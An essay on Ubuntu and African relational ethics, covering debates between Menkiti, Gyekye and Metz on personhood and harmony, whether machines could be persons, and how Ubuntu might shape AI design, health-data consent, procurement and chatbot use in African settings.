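The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti started from a sentence by John Mbiti, a scholar of African thought: "I am, because we are." Menkiti argued in 1984 that in African thought the community defines who is a person. Babies are human, but they become persons gradually as they take on the obligations of their place in the community, and some people fail to do so. As evidence, he pointed out that speakers of English and many other languages call a baby "it", and that African communities give old people elaborate funerals but mourn a dead child with little ceremony.

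The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye answers Menkiti in *Person and community in African thought* (Gyekye, 2002). Gyekye is surprised that Menkiti draws a conclusion about African thought from English grammar. Akan uses the same pronoun for people of every age and for animals, so by Menkiti's reasoning an old man would not be a person either. Akan mourners restrain their grief over a dead child because they believe that too much grief could make the mother infertile or drive the child too far away to be born again. An old person who achieved little may get a plain funeral. Gyekye concludes that people can fail to achieve social status but are still persons.

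In Gyekye's own view, people are communal by nature, but they are also naturally able to reason, choose and tell right from wrong. The community nurtures these capacities without creating them, so a person has moral standing before anyone recognises it. Even the insult "he is not a person" supports this, since it implies that the man was capable of behaving better. Gyekye calls his position moderate communitarianism. It includes individual rights, but duties come before them, and a community may occasionally override a right for the common good.

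Gyekye is more convincing about the pronouns and the funerals. But some defenders of Menkiti think he was describing a moral and social achievement, in which case the two views are closer than they look. A newborn can have a full claim to food and protection before anyone would praise her as "a real person". The disagreement becomes serious if a community makes protection depend on the achievement. An adult with a severe intellectual disability may never carry out the obligations Menkiti had in mind, so his account needs a separate reason to protect her. Gyekye's account needs one too, since he counts children as persons because they will later be capable of moral judgement, and she may never be.

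### The court and the commission

South African institutions took up Ubuntu soon after apartheid ended. In 1995, the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in *S v Makwanyane*. Justice Yvonne Mokgoro wrote that human rights derive from the dignity of each person, and that the spirit of ubuntu embraces the same idea. She described life and dignity as "like two sides of the same coin" and wrote that ubuntu embodied both. Metz writes that the court's justices have uniformly found ubuntu incompatible with capital punishment.

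People also credit Ubuntu with shaping the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Tutu chaired. The commission could grant amnesty for political crimes to people who told the whole truth about them. Tutu called social harmony "the greatest good" and listed anger, resentment and lust for revenge among the things that corrode it.

Mokgoro and Tutu used the word "ubuntu" for two different values, the dignity of each individual and harmony between people. These values can conflict. If a widow wants her husband's killer to stand trial, someone who starts from her dignity will see a claim that the state should answer, while someone who starts from harmony may see an obstacle to peace. Both could appeal to ubuntu, so using the word doesn't establish which of them is right.

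### Metz's principle

Metz set out to find one principle that could stand beside utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. He first collected twelve moral judgements. Six are common to Africans and Westerners, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money or to break a promise for a small gain. The other six are more common in Africa. They hold that, other things being equal, it is wrong to:

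- make policy in the face of dissent instead of seeking consensus
- make retribution the central aim of criminal justice
- create wealth mainly by competing
- distribute wealth mainly by individual rights and not by need
- ignore other people and the community's traditions
- fail to marry and have children

He thought a good principle should imply and explain all twelve. He found six candidates in the literature on African ethics and rejected five.

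| An act is right insofar as it ... | Metz's objection |
|---|---|
| respects human dignity | If dignity means free choice, this can't explain the duty to reconcile. If it means the value of life, it can't explain why lying is wrong when no life is at risk. |
| improves other people's well-being | It would allow secret theft for the greater good. |
| improves well-being without violating rights | Consensus and tradition are often inefficient ways to make people better off. |
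| develops one's own social nature | It could let someone kill for a kidney, since only the living can develop themselves. It also gives the wrong reason for helping others. |
| supports groups whose survival is under threat | It leaves out duties that have nothing to do with poverty, such as keeping promises. |

Metz thought the sixth candidate, Tutu's idea of harmony, was promising but vague. Metz's own principle is that an act is right just insofar as it honours relationships in which people share an identity and show solidarity with one another, and wrong insofar as it does not.

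People share an identity when they each think of the group as "we", include one another in that "we", and coordinate their efforts to reach common goals. The opposite is division, which includes trying to subordinate others. Solidarity, which Metz also calls good-will, means wishing someone well, believing they deserve help, and helping them for their own sake. It also involves feeling glad when they do well and sorry when they are hurt. Its opposite is ill-will, as in sadism.

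Shared identity and solidarity can each exist without the other. Managers and workers at a telephone company may say "we" while caring little for each other. Metz also imagines two strangers in separate rooms who keep pressing buttons that send each other meals or money, and who have good will but no sense of "we". He thinks solidarity matters more, because the party that enforced apartheid had a strong shared identity. But the best relationships combine the two, and he compares the combination to friendship, or love in a broad sense.

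The verb in the principle also matters. In his chapter for Ukpokolo, Metz writes of *promoting* such relationships, but adds that the theory needs limits on how people may do so. If a lie would destroy one friendship and create two, someone who only had to promote friendship should tell it, but someone who had to honour friendship should not. Molefe (2017), in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, quotes a 2009 version in which Metz had already moved to "prizing" relationships. In a later version, quoted by Segun (2024) in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, a right act prizes other *people* for their natural capacity to relate harmoniously. This change matters for how the theory treats rescuers, dissenters and machines.

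### A mother and a stranger

Suppose a woman reaches a flooded house and has time to pull out either her mother, who is 80, or a stranger of 30.

A classical utilitarian adds up well-being. The stranger may have fifty years to live and the mother ten, so the daughter should save the stranger unless her own grief and other effects outweigh the difference. A utilitarian can say that the world goes better when people are loyal to their families, but then the mother's claim depends on whether such loyalty has good results.

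For a Kantian, the mother and the stranger have equal dignity because both can reason and choose. The daughter can save only one of them, and doing so doesn't use either merely as a means. Kant's duty to help others leaves some room for choice, so she may save her mother, though dignity gives her mother no stronger claim to be saved than the stranger has.

On Metz's principle, the daughter should save her mother. Molefe notes that Metz gives existing relationships priority over ones that people could have but don't, and the daughter and her mother have spoken of themselves as "we" and looked after each other for decades. The stranger still counts morally because they are capable of the same kind of relationship. The daughter must not push the stranger under the water to reach her mother, and if her mother is already safe, she should go back for the stranger.

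Molefe objects that this gives the daughter the wrong thing to think about. In his own example, a parent sees two people drowning and recognises one as his daughter. The parent should be thinking about her, not about their relationship. Metz can reply that solidarity means acting for the other person's own sake. Molefe answers that Metz also requires a shared identity, which absurdly implies that a stranger who rescued the girl would not have acted fully rightly. The later wording removes most of this difficulty, since a stranger who pulls a girl from a river honours her capacity for relationships even if they never meet again.

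Another of Molefe's cases is harder to answer. He imagines having enough money to pay either for his own doctorate, which is his life's project, or for a friend's first degree. Helping the friend expresses a relationship and studying does not, so Metz's principle seems to favour helping the friend. Gyekye thinks people have duties to themselves, which gives him a reply that Metz's principle does not provide. He writes that people have a life to live and must be able to make plans for it.

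### How much of it is reconstruction

Metz openly says that he constructed his theory and did not set out to report what most Africans believe. He accepts that few people may hold the principle that unifies their judgements. He also chose to leave God and the ancestors out of the theory's foundations, partly because he prefers a secular ethics. This is a large omission, because in the tradition Imafidon describes in *African philosophy's challenge to Western reductionism*, ancestors, deities, trees and rivers belong to the community along with human beings.

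Other parts of the doctrine have a recent history too. The books about Ubuntu that Metz discusses date from 1980 onwards, and one of the earliest and most cited is a 1995 work on management. Gyekye observes that after independence, leaders such as Kwame Nkrumah and Léopold Senghor traced their socialism to communal traditions. He rejects their version and argues for his own, but admits that it is "not too clear" which of the two, if either, is found in African traditions.

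Customs of sharing harvests, welcoming travellers and talking until everyone agrees are much older than any of these books, but the attempt to derive them all from one principle is modern. The principle could still be true, and Kant also claimed to be systematising what ordinary people already thought. However, a minister who presents Ubuntu as an ancient code is claiming a historical authority that the principle lacks.

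### "The end of ubuntu"

Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013), in *The end of ubuntu*, make this complaint and go much further. They argue that South Africa's new black elite promoted Ubuntu after apartheid, partly through the government slogan *Batho Pele* ("people first"), to restore the dignity of the black majority and forge a black identity. They say similar campaigns elsewhere in Africa all ended in public failure. Such campaigns rely on what Matolino and Kwindingwi call a narrative of return, in which Africans lived in harmony until Europeans conquered them, and can now be authentic Africans again. Leaders who tell this story tend to shut out other ideas of how to be African.

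They also argue that Ubuntu needs the small, close communities in which it arose, where people knew and depended on one another. Industry and city life, they say, have mostly destroyed the conditions for such communities.

Metz replied in *Just the beginning for ubuntu* (2014). He agrees that narratives of return do harm, but denies that misuse refutes a theory. People have used the theory of evolution to argue against helping the poor, but the theory is still true. He adds that philosophers should use any influence they may have on politicians to criticise the misuse.

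Metz answers the argument about small communities by saying that hospitality to strangers is as central to Ubuntu as closeness to neighbours. He also defends impersonal institutions. A clerk who treats applicants as numbers shows little ubuntu, but a state that paid benefits according to how well people got on with the clerk would show even less. Finally, he suggests modern versions of old practices such as *letsema*, in which villagers moved from field to field to bring in everyone's harvest. A government could organise school libraries in a similar way, with builders supplying rooms, wealthier families giving books and retired people running them.

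Metz also proposes a housing compound for families, with a shared play area and adults nearby to notice abuse. He imagines it might forbid outdoor play before homework is done, or turn off television broadcasts between 16:30 and 19:00. Some parents would love to live there, but others would feel watched, and the example shows how quickly care for one's neighbours can turn into supervision. Metz recommends pilot schemes, which would be the right way to find out how families respond.

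*A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (Matolino, 2015) describes the original recommendation as giving up Ubuntu both as a way of life and as an ethical theory. The changes in South African society are good evidence against the way of life, at least in its old form. They don't show that people have no duty to treat one another as friends, just as widespread lying doesn't show that honesty is obsolete. But an ethic that requires more closeness than a city allows will often give city residents little guidance, and Metz had to explain why less closeness was better in the case of his clerk.

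### Dissenters

Critics call the pressure to conform the "dark side" of Ubuntu. Metz built his theory to explain, among other judgements, that people should uphold communal norms and that they should marry and have children. The second judgement counts against anyone who wants neither a spouse nor children. Horsthemke explains in *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* that Menkiti ties personhood to seniority as well as moral maturity. This adds to the pressure on young people, because the elders they disagree with are, in a sense, more fully persons.

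Metz thinks that minorities feel less excluded by consensus than by majority rule. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu proposed a parliament without parties whose members would pass only what all of them agreed to. But requiring unanimity protects existing laws, since one member could block a bill to let daughters inherit even if the other ninety-nine supported it. Pressuring a dissenter to give in, as happened to the woman in Addis Ababa, is fine if the dissenter is defending an injustice but frightening if they are resisting one.

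Metz's definitions offer some protection here. A woman whose relatives wear her down until she gives in has not come to share their goals, and relatives who do this for the sake of peace are not acting for her sake, so her surrender isn't harmony on his theory. In a 2011 article, Metz went further and based human dignity on people's capacity for community, which makes human rights violations severe degradations of that capacity. A government that jails a critic, for example, cuts her off from other people and treats her as an enemy.

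Oyowe finds this theory inadequate and thinks it veers towards the liberal tradition. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, accepts that ubuntu is an important value but doubts that it can ground human rights on its own. Their doubts are reasonable, because it is hard to see why a person's capacity for *relationships* should be the reason she may refuse to marry, leave her religion and live by herself. The simpler reason is that it is her life. Gyekye can give this reason more easily, because he thinks individuals can step back from their community's values and reject them outright. He also credits such people with moral progress, since customs change when somebody questions them. But he lets the community override rights at times, and he does not say precisely when.

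### Women and the duty to have children

The maxim is gender-neutral because it refers to persons, but the judgements that philosophers use to interpret it are less neutral. Metz reports that many Africans see a moral reason to find a spouse of the opposite sex and have children, and that communities often welcome polygamy because it produces more children. His theory explains the duty to have children by saying that they enlarge the "we", but women carry most of the burden of enlarging it.

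A defender of Ubuntu can use Metz's definitions against patriarchal readings of it. Metz counts subordinating other people as division, so a husband who rules his wife is not sharing an identity with her in the required sense. A man who takes a second wife against the wishes of the first also fails to show the first wife solidarity. In his reply to Matolino and Kwindingwi, Metz writes that Ubuntu is now well placed to move away from the sexism associated with it.

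This works against open domination, but less well when a woman has grown up wanting whatever her husband wants. The couple say "we", pursue the same goals and care for each other, but he makes every decision. To call this subordination, a critic needs a standard of equality that doesn't depend on how harmonious the marriage feels. Crediting a theory for matching common judgements is also part of the problem. If some of those judgements come from societies where men had more say, matching them isn't always a virtue.

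### Precision and geography

Yilma complains that a developer cannot tell from the maxim what to build, and this complaint has some support from inside the tradition. Metz cites a 1998 article by Justice Mokgoro for the view that nobody can codify African morality and that people know it when they see it. A judge can perhaps work that way because she hears arguments and gives reasons, but this approach is less helpful to people who have to predict what she will decide.

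Metz's definitions are a clear improvement, since two people can check whether a relationship involves common goals or care for another's sake. He admits that his chapter leaves much open, such as whether an act is right if it was likely to create harmony but didn't, and what to do when outsiders would gain more than one's own family. But vagueness is no longer the main complaint. When Metz recently answered six papers about his later book, *A Relational Moral Theory*, he noted that they dealt mainly with its practical applications, which critics can dispute only if the theory is precise enough to have clear implications.

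Languages related to Nguni have their own forms of "ubuntu", such as *hunhu* in Shona and *utu* in Swahili. The theory also draws on traditions from outside the area where these words are used. Gyekye and Wiredu wrote mostly about the Akan, whose language is not closely related to Nguni and has a different vocabulary for persons. Metz excludes Arab North Africa and says he is describing "tendencies, not essences" in the rest of the continent. Segun, who leaves out works of francophone origin, warns readers not to treat African ethics as uniform. He compares calling relational ethics African with calling gridiron football American, since people elsewhere play it but the style is distinctive.

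The comparison is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that all Americans play. Ubuntu can be an African contribution to ethics without being what all Africans believe, and this is the best way to understand Metz's theory. A ministry in Dakar or Addis Ababa has no more reason to accept the theory than one in Oslo, unless its citizens find the arguments or the underlying judgements persuasive.

### Could a machine be a person?

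Menkiti wrote that people attain personhood by carrying out their obligations, and linked it to "a widened maturity of ethical sense". On this account, a community's declaration would not be enough to make a machine a person. The officials who gave the robot seal Paro a family register appeared to make such a declaration, but Paro has no obligations. A machine that kept its promises, looked after people and answered for its failures would have a stronger claim. Since Menkiti's personhood comes in degrees, such a machine might have some of it without having as much as an elder.

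For Gyekye, recognition would make no difference unless the machine already had its own will and could make moral judgements. He offers two grounds for human dignity. One is the Akan belief that each person has a soul from God, which would probably rule out machines. The other is the capacity for reason and choice, which machines might in principle have.

Metz (2012) asks the broader question of which beings deserve moral consideration, and argues that the greater a being's capacity for communal relationships with us, the greater its moral status. A being can take part in these relationships as a subject, by identifying with others and caring for them, or as an object, when others identify with it and care for it. A newborn, for example, can be loved before she can love others. Segun argues that the same reasoning could give moral status to care robots, robot nannies and possibly sex robots,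 whether or not they are conscious, though probably not to autonomous weapons or self-driving cars.

This argument is too quick, because solidarity in Metz's sense means helping someone for their own sake and being sorry when they are harmed, and only something that can be better or worse off can receive that. The owners who bring an AIBO to a Buddhist funeral feel real affection, but they can't benefit the robot dog if nothing can go well or badly for it. Segun partly concedes this when he speaks of an entity that is *deserving* of solidarity. Affection can't make an entity deserving, because then a child could give a doll moral status by loving it.

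Imafidon's tradition offers a place for machines that doesn't depend on this. In West African ceremonies, the eldest person breaks a kola nut and shares it, and those present say that whoever brings kola brings life. The nut belongs to the community and has a force of its own, but a human has to release that force. A machine could perhaps belong in the same way, and people could owe it respect or careful handling without thinking it was a person.

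A machine would come closest to being a person on Metz's theory if it could take part in communal relationships as a subject. AI agents can already coordinate with people towards a common goal, and a chatbot can say "we", but for solidarity, the machine would also have to wish someone well, act for that person's sake and feel something when they suffered. Followers of Metz would have to study a machine's mind to find out whether it does these things, just as a utilitarian would to find out whether it feels pleasure or pain.

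## What Ubuntu changes in the design of AI

Most writers who apply Ubuntu to AI focus more on how people should build and govern machines than on whether a machine could be a person. Anye Nyamnjoh complains on Afrika Techno Policy that much of their work follows the same pattern. An author describes a familiar problem, such as bias, loss of privacy or dependence on foreign companies, then offers Ubuntu as an alternative that promotes care, harmony and shared responsibility. The author does not say what a ministry that accepted Ubuntu would do that one committed to fairness or sustainability would not. Advocates can answer this complaint by naming a decision that Ubuntu would change, and some do this better than others.

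### Who gives the machine its orders

Coeckelbergh writes that an Ubuntu robot may well be technically the same artefact as a Western one. But a Western care robot serves the individual whose home it is in, whereas an Ubuntu robot would take its goals from the family or the community, perhaps through individuals. If a widower tells his robot to cancel Sunday lunch with his relatives because he wants to be left alone, a robot that works for him cancels it, while one that works for the family might leave the lunch in the calendar or tell his daughter that he has been turning people away. Engineers could make this change by altering who has permission to instruct the robot.

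Designers would also have to decide which relatives count. Coeckelbergh does not explain how a group settles what it wants, and in many homes the robot would end up following the goals of whoever controls its account. He recommends that people from Ubuntu cultures help to interpret the tradition. Their help would improve the robot's default settings, but it would not resolve disagreements within a family, such as one about lunch.

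He also predicts that companion robots for lonely people are unlikely to catch on where people still find company in their community. He thinks the West needs the ideas behind an Ubuntu robot more than Africa does, because they might lead Western users to question their individualism. A company that agreed might build a robot that arranges visits instead of replacing visitors, although he acknowledges that some makers of social robots already try to do this.

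Mhlambi is concerned with automated decisions, such as police forecasts of who will commit a crime. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises his thesis that the harms such systems cause are in essence violations of relational personhood. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), he reasons that Western thought treated rationality as what makes someone a person, which encouraged people to treat one another as separate individuals with data to mine. Ubuntu instead bases personhood on relationships and judges conduct by whether it serves social progress, social harmony and human dignity.

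Suppose a city discovers that its policing software flags too many people from poor districts. An engineer who sees this as a problem of bias would correct the software and keep it. On Mhlambi's view, the corrected version would still reduce people to data points and treat them as separate from their community, so the city should drop it. This differs from the engineer's decision, though a civil libertarian who opposes mass surveillance would also drop the software. Mhlambi's three aims can also conflict. If residents of a district with many burglaries ask for cameras, harmony may favour installing them even though dignity counts against it.

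In an interview reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi said that a process of seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this is fine. A company that took his advice would postpone a launch while people were still raising objections. But delay also does harm if the product is something like a better test for tuberculosis.

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) make more modest use of Ubuntu in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*. They propose it as a guide to applying the principles that most AI guidelines already share, such as justice and autonomy. For example, a European framework interprets justice to include sharing the benefits of AI fairly. But a few rich countries keep most of the wealth, even though computer chips use Congolese cobalt and AI is trained partly on African data. Gwagwa and colleagues want guidelines to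 specify how to include the people whose resources made the technology possible.

This could change a mining contract, but they do not suggest what share anyone should get. They write that communitarianism can be a virtue, a procedure and an outcome. A developer needs to know which to aim for, because a village can follow a fair procedure and still reach an ungenerous decision.

### A hospital and its records

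Researchers in health have worked out more of the details. *The Ubuntu Way* (Odero, Nderitu and Samuel, 2024) proposes four principles for AI health research in Africa: researchers should work openly with the whole community, support it so that nobody misses out on care, prioritise research whose benefits will reach the most vulnerable, and let the community share in decisions. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that trust in AI is a moral relationship between the people who make a system and the people who live with it, and that an auditor cannot simply certify it. Its principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", meaning that developers explain from the start what a system is for and why they designed it as they did. One of the paper's two examples is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics.

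Suppose a public hospital in a South African town wants to build such a system with a software company and train it on the records of 30,000 patients. The records show which drugs doctors prescribed, what other illnesses the patients had and which local bacteria resisted treatment.

The hospital first needs permission to use the records. If it relies on individual consent, it sends each patient a form, and perhaps 24,000 sign. It then trains the model on those patients' records, and the town has no collective say. Odero and colleagues would also require communal approval and the endorsement of local gatekeepers, so the hospital would have to stop if the town refused, even with 24,000 signatures. Amugongo and colleagues would bring patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers together to decide what the system should achieve and which data it needs.

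The best reason for this extra step is that the model also affects people who refused. It might learn that men from a certain mine hostel seldom finish their tablets. A doctor might then hesitate to prescribe a long course to a man from that hostel who never shared his record. His refusal would not protect him from what the model learned about his neighbours. Nyamnjoh exempts work on consent and privacy from the complaint about empty appeals to Ubuntu for this sort of reason. Data about one person affects others, and companies extract knowledge from patterns across whole populations.

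Patients may also change their minds. Under individual consent, a patient can withdraw her record from the next round of training, but removing one record among thousands barely changes the model. Amugongo and colleagues would strengthen this right by letting patients choose which later uses to allow, without any penalty for refusing. Communal approval seems to imply a communal right to withdraw. If the company decided to sell the model to insurers, the town could take back its approval and end the project, so the hospital would need a plan for working without the system.

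The biggest difference may be who benefits. A consent form doesn't have to promise patients anything, and the company might sell the model to private clinics in Johannesburg. Odero and colleagues say such research should go ahead only if the infrastructure exists to share the resulting technology fairly, taking account of the most vulnerable. Before training anything, the hospital would have to show that outlying clinics had electricity, computers and the antibiotics the system would recommend. If they didn't, the project would stop even if every patient had consented.

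This rule would prevent many of the short pilot projects that never become part of a health service. Applied strictly, it would also keep research out of the poorest districts, which have the least infrastructure and may need the research most. The hospital could avoid this by requiring the company to equip the clinics in return for access to the records.

Some people have no records to share. Gwagwa and colleagues distinguish the "uncounted", who appear in no database, from the "discounted", who appear in one but are too poor to interest companies or governments. A farm worker who has never reached the hospital is uncounted, so the hospital will not send her a form. If somebody asked, people at a public meeting might notice that she was missing.

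Finally, the system will make mistakes. If it recommends the wrong antibiotic and a patient nearly dies, her consent form will not show who is responsible, and the doctor and the company may blame each other. Amugongo and colleagues want the team responsible to admit the failure, investigate it and repair the damage. They also want the hospital to publish failure rates, return to an earlier version if an update makes the advice worse, and set up a committee of everyone affected to review the system. Unlike a private settlement, this would let the whole town learn what went wrong. But if everyone shares responsibility, the injured patient may have nobody to claim compensation from. She needs a particular institution that owes it to her, and ordinary negligence law could provide this without any reference to Ubuntu.

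Amugongo and colleagues have not tested their approach in a hospital. They describe it as a theoretical model, illustrate it with imagined cases and offer no way to measure whether trust has grown. They also expect patients to accept vulnerability as part of the relationship, but acknowledge that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust AI. If few people come to the hospital's meetings, the hospital should not assume that patients have failed to do their part.

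### When one patient refuses

Suppose the town approves the project but one patient refuses. She has HIV, and the town is small enough for someone to recognise her from her age and the dates of her treatment. Whether the hospital may use her record depends on how it combines the town's decision with hers.

| Patient | Town | If only the patient decides | If both must agree | If only the town decides |
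|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Used | Used | Used |
| Agrees | Refuses | Used | Not used | Not used |
| Refuses | Agrees | Not used | Not used | Used |
| Refuses | Refuses | Not used | Not used | Not used |

Odero and colleagues describe consent as requiring both individual agreement and communal approval. If a patient refuses, the hospital leaves her record out, just as it would under individual consent. But a patient who wants to contribute loses the freedom to do so if the town says no. Someone with a rare infection, for example, might badly want researchers to have her data.

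Their framework also links communalism to "the greatest good for the greatest number", a utilitarian formula under which a large benefit to the town could outweigh the woman's objection. The formula is odd in an Ubuntu framework, since Gwagwa and colleagues present African ethicists as rejecting utilitarianism. In this case even a utilitarian would probably respect her refusal, because one record in 30,000 adds almost nothing to the model, and using it against her will might frighten other patients away.

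The case becomes harder if most patients with HIV refuse to share their records. The model would then learn little about treating infections in people with HIV, and its advice might be worse for all of them, including those who agreed to share. The town would have good reason to try to persuade those who refused, but persuasion by nurses and neighbours can easily turn into pressure, and the result would not count as harmony under Metz's theory.

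The hospital could reduce the pressure by not telling the committee which patients refuse, and by having someone other than a patient's own nurse ask for her consent. It could also find out what patients fear and, if they fear gossip, make the records more secure. Amugongo and colleagues suggest testing whether people could use the system's recommendations to coerce others, and the hospital could test its consent process in the same way.

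The town's approval is also a problem. Odero and colleagues say that Ubuntu's biggest limitation in practice is that it doesn't make clear who "the community" is. They add that the idea was historically local, and that people often limited full personhood to their own ethnic group or related ones. A hospital near a mine is likely to treat migrants from several countries. If a council of long-established families approves the use of everyone's records, it decides for patients whom some of its members may not regard as part of the community. An individual right to refuse protects those patients better than the council does.

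### Whether other theories give the same answers

A Danish hospital could hold the same workshops and publish the same failure rates without knowing about Ubuntu. Amugongo and colleagues cite research on human-computer interaction to support designing systems with users, and they describe communal ideas in Confucian, Russian and Latin American thought. Gwagwa and colleagues also say that a relational approach is not unique to Africa. We can see what Ubuntu adds by asking whether its closest alternatives would lead the hospital to the same decisions.

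One rival to Ubuntu is group privacy, the idea that a group can have an interest in how others use data about it, beyond its members' separate interests. Both ideas explain equally well why the men in the mine hostel have a complaint. But group privacy also covers groups that exist only because a model has sorted people into them, such as patients who live far from a bus stop and collect their tablets late. An Ubuntu-based process that relies on meetings and local leaders could easily miss these patients, who may never have met. In other ways group privacy requires less than Ubuntu, since it gives the hospital no reason to equip outlying clinics.

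Feminist relational ethics is closer to Ubuntu. One of its main ideas is relational autonomy, the view that people make choices within relationships that can support or undermine their ability to choose. Nyamnjoh names both feminist ethics and Ubuntu as sources for seeing privacy as a collective responsibility. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Tiribelli (2023) builds an account of relational autonomy from both Ubuntu and moral philosophy. In *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, Payberah concludes that feminist AI is less about particular tools or principles than about how people do the work and who is accountable for it. A feminist with this outlook would welcome the workshops and the duty to repair harm, but would be more suspicious of the gatekeepers. If a headman endorsed the project, she would want to know whether the women in the town could safely have opposed it.

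Ubuntu would differ more from both rivals if it implied that the patient with HIV *ought* to share her record, even though nobody may force her to. This is plausible, since Yilma observes that Western ethics tends to focus on rights and Ubuntu more on duties. Her doctors learned what to prescribe partly from earlier patients, so perhaps she owes the same help to later ones. A utilitarian could also defend such a duty, but would drop it if her record made no difference. An advocate of Ubuntu could say that she should contribute anyway, as people contribute to a harvest. Advocates who want to show that Ubuntu changes the analysis should state whether they accept that she has a duty even then.

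Hospital managers who need to know what to do should welcome the overlap between Ubuntu and other traditions, because a policy that several traditions support is less likely to depend on one tradition's mistake. But the overlap counts against the claim that AI ethics will miss something important without Ubuntu.

Gwagwa and colleagues argue that drawing on an African value would have practical and symbolic benefits for people largely excluded from the discussion. Overlap between Ubuntu and other ethical traditions doesn't weaken this claim. A patient in Limpopo may prefer rules explained in terms her grandmother would recognise, even if a Danish committee could have written the same rules. However, a company could exploit this preference by calling its ordinary user workshops "Ubuntu" and presenting them as respect for local values.

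### Mines, waste and the women who live nearby

The other exception Nyamnjoh discusses is a 2025 paper by Mensah and van Wynsberghe on "sustainable AI" from an African feminist standpoint. They argue that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu can help keep women marginalized, and that this must be addressed before Ubuntu can guide the development of AI. Their examples are rural women who farm and care for others near mines that supply materials for AI or dumps that receive its electronic waste. According to Nyamnjoh, they say mainstream debates about sustainable AI often leave out these women's lives.

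Mensah and van Wynsberghe's version of Ubuntu would change whose agreement a company needs. A mining company might have permission from a chief and a ministry without having asked any of the women who farm beside the site. The two also regard shifting AI's environmental harms to Africa as a breach of solidarity, whereas people usually regard it as a failure of consent or compliance that a company can correct with better paperwork. In their view, a contract that a government signed willingly could still be wrong if it ruined the land of villagers who got nothing in return.

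They also describe damage to nature as a break in a spiritual order that includes ancestors, deities and future generations. A company that sees pollution as a cost can pay compensation and continue polluting, but if the damage wrongs the ancestors, money may not settle the matter. Few Western guidelines on AI would include this Ubuntu view of damage. However, the view depends on beliefs that Metz left out of his theory, and a regulator whose citizens hold many different beliefs would need another reason to act on it. Nyamnjoh also finds that the paper gives little detail on how its values would change institutions.

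Odero and colleagues' framework suggests one such change because it covers the manufacture, use and disposal of equipment. They describe people who make a living by recovering minerals from discarded devices with acid baths, which harm their own and their families' health. An ethics committee concerned only with patients' consent would approve the hospital's antibiotic project. One that followed the framework would also ask how the hospital will dispose of its old servers, and could withhold approval until the hospital had a safe plan.

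### Conditions for buying AI

African countries get most of their AI systems from abroad, so their governments often have the most influence when they choose a supplier. In *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework*, Primus (2026), a computational linguist at the University of Johannesburg, proposes that governments use Ubuntu as a basis for negotiation. Primus announced two documents, the Ubuntu AI Framework and the Ubuntu AI Scorecard, which came out of a gathering of researchers, artists, technologists and civil society groups. The scorecard assesses partnerships on ownership, skills, data sovereignty, governance and socio-economic impact.

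The scorecard could change which system a government buys. Suppose one firm offers a health ministry a cheap translation system run from overseas. Another charges a third more but will train local engineers and store the recordings in the country. A ministry that looked only at price and accuracy might choose the first firm, but using the scorecard might lead it to choose the second. How much extra it should pay would depend on how it weighted the five criteria, and Primus does not specify the weights in the article.

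None of the criteria depends on Ubuntu. A Polish or Brazilian government building up its own industry could ask for the same things. The criteria also concern relations between governments and companies more than relations between people. A ministry could own its system, employ local engineers and still use the system to spy on citizens, unless the governance score reflected this.

In February 2026 Primus described both documents as forthcoming and gave no results from using them. Researchers could test the scorecard by comparing ministries that adopt it with similar ones that don't, and checking a few years later which can run their systems without the supplier.

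### Who gets to talk to a person

A hospital could satisfy all these conditions and still leave its poorer patients talking to a machine. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, calls this danger "relational apartheid", in which people with fewer resources increasingly deal with machines while others still deal with human beings. In allAfrica's *Could AI Create a New Form of Inequality in South Africa?* (2026), Naidoo gives the example of companies that make customers get past a chatbot before reaching staff. Counselling, tutoring and health advice could also shift to machines where professionals are scarce.

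The argument rests on Ubuntu's relational view of persons. A chatbot can produce consoling words, but it can't be vulnerable in return, forgive anyone or answer for its conduct as a person does. So it can't give people the kind of recognition that Ubuntu connects with dignity. If organisations replace staff with chatbots mainly where people are poor, the poor will lose the most recognition. Naidoo also fears that chatbots may train people to expect relationships without the effort they involve.

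The claim about who will get the machines is a prediction. It is plausible in a country as unequal as South Africa, but wealthier people might use chatbots more, since they have better phones and connections. The claim about habits is also a prediction, which researchers could test by following new chatbot users for several years and asking the people around them whether they had changed.

One objection is that many poor patients now have nobody to talk to, and for them a chatbot is better than nothing. Naidoo accepts that AI can help people reach services, and that careful use could create more room for human care. But if a chatbot made poor patients healthier than an overworked nurse could, someone who cared only about equal health would have no complaint. Naidoo would still object, because nobody would have recognised those patients as persons. Ubuntu therefore changes what counts as inequality,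 though an ethic of care might support the same conclusion.

This difference affects what an organisation does with the time that AI saves. If the antibiotic system saves each doctor half an hour a day, the hospital can cut jobs or let doctors spend longer with patients. Naidoo's argument favours longer visits. Amugongo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about schools, where they want AI tutors to support teachers and never replace them. South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council likewise warns in *Bridging innovation and inequality* that replacing community-based workers in health and social services may weaken trust and reciprocity. In response, a hospital could publish how long patients in each district wait to speak to a person.

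Naidoo thinks designers can build systems that support communities, but that treating AI itself as a bearer of ubuntu misunderstands both what persons are and the history of the tradition. If that is right, a clinic does little for ubuntu by having its chatbot greet an older woman as "mama" and talk about what "we" should do. It would do better to program the chatbot to detect when she needs a nurse, and to make sure a nurse can come.

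## Giving language models the values of a culture

A clinic that wants a chatbot will probably rent a language model from a large company rather than train its own. Before the clinic gives it any instructions, the model will tend to give some answers about family, religion and authority over others. Researchers who want to measure or change these tendencies have mostly relied on opinion surveys.

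### Where a model's values come from

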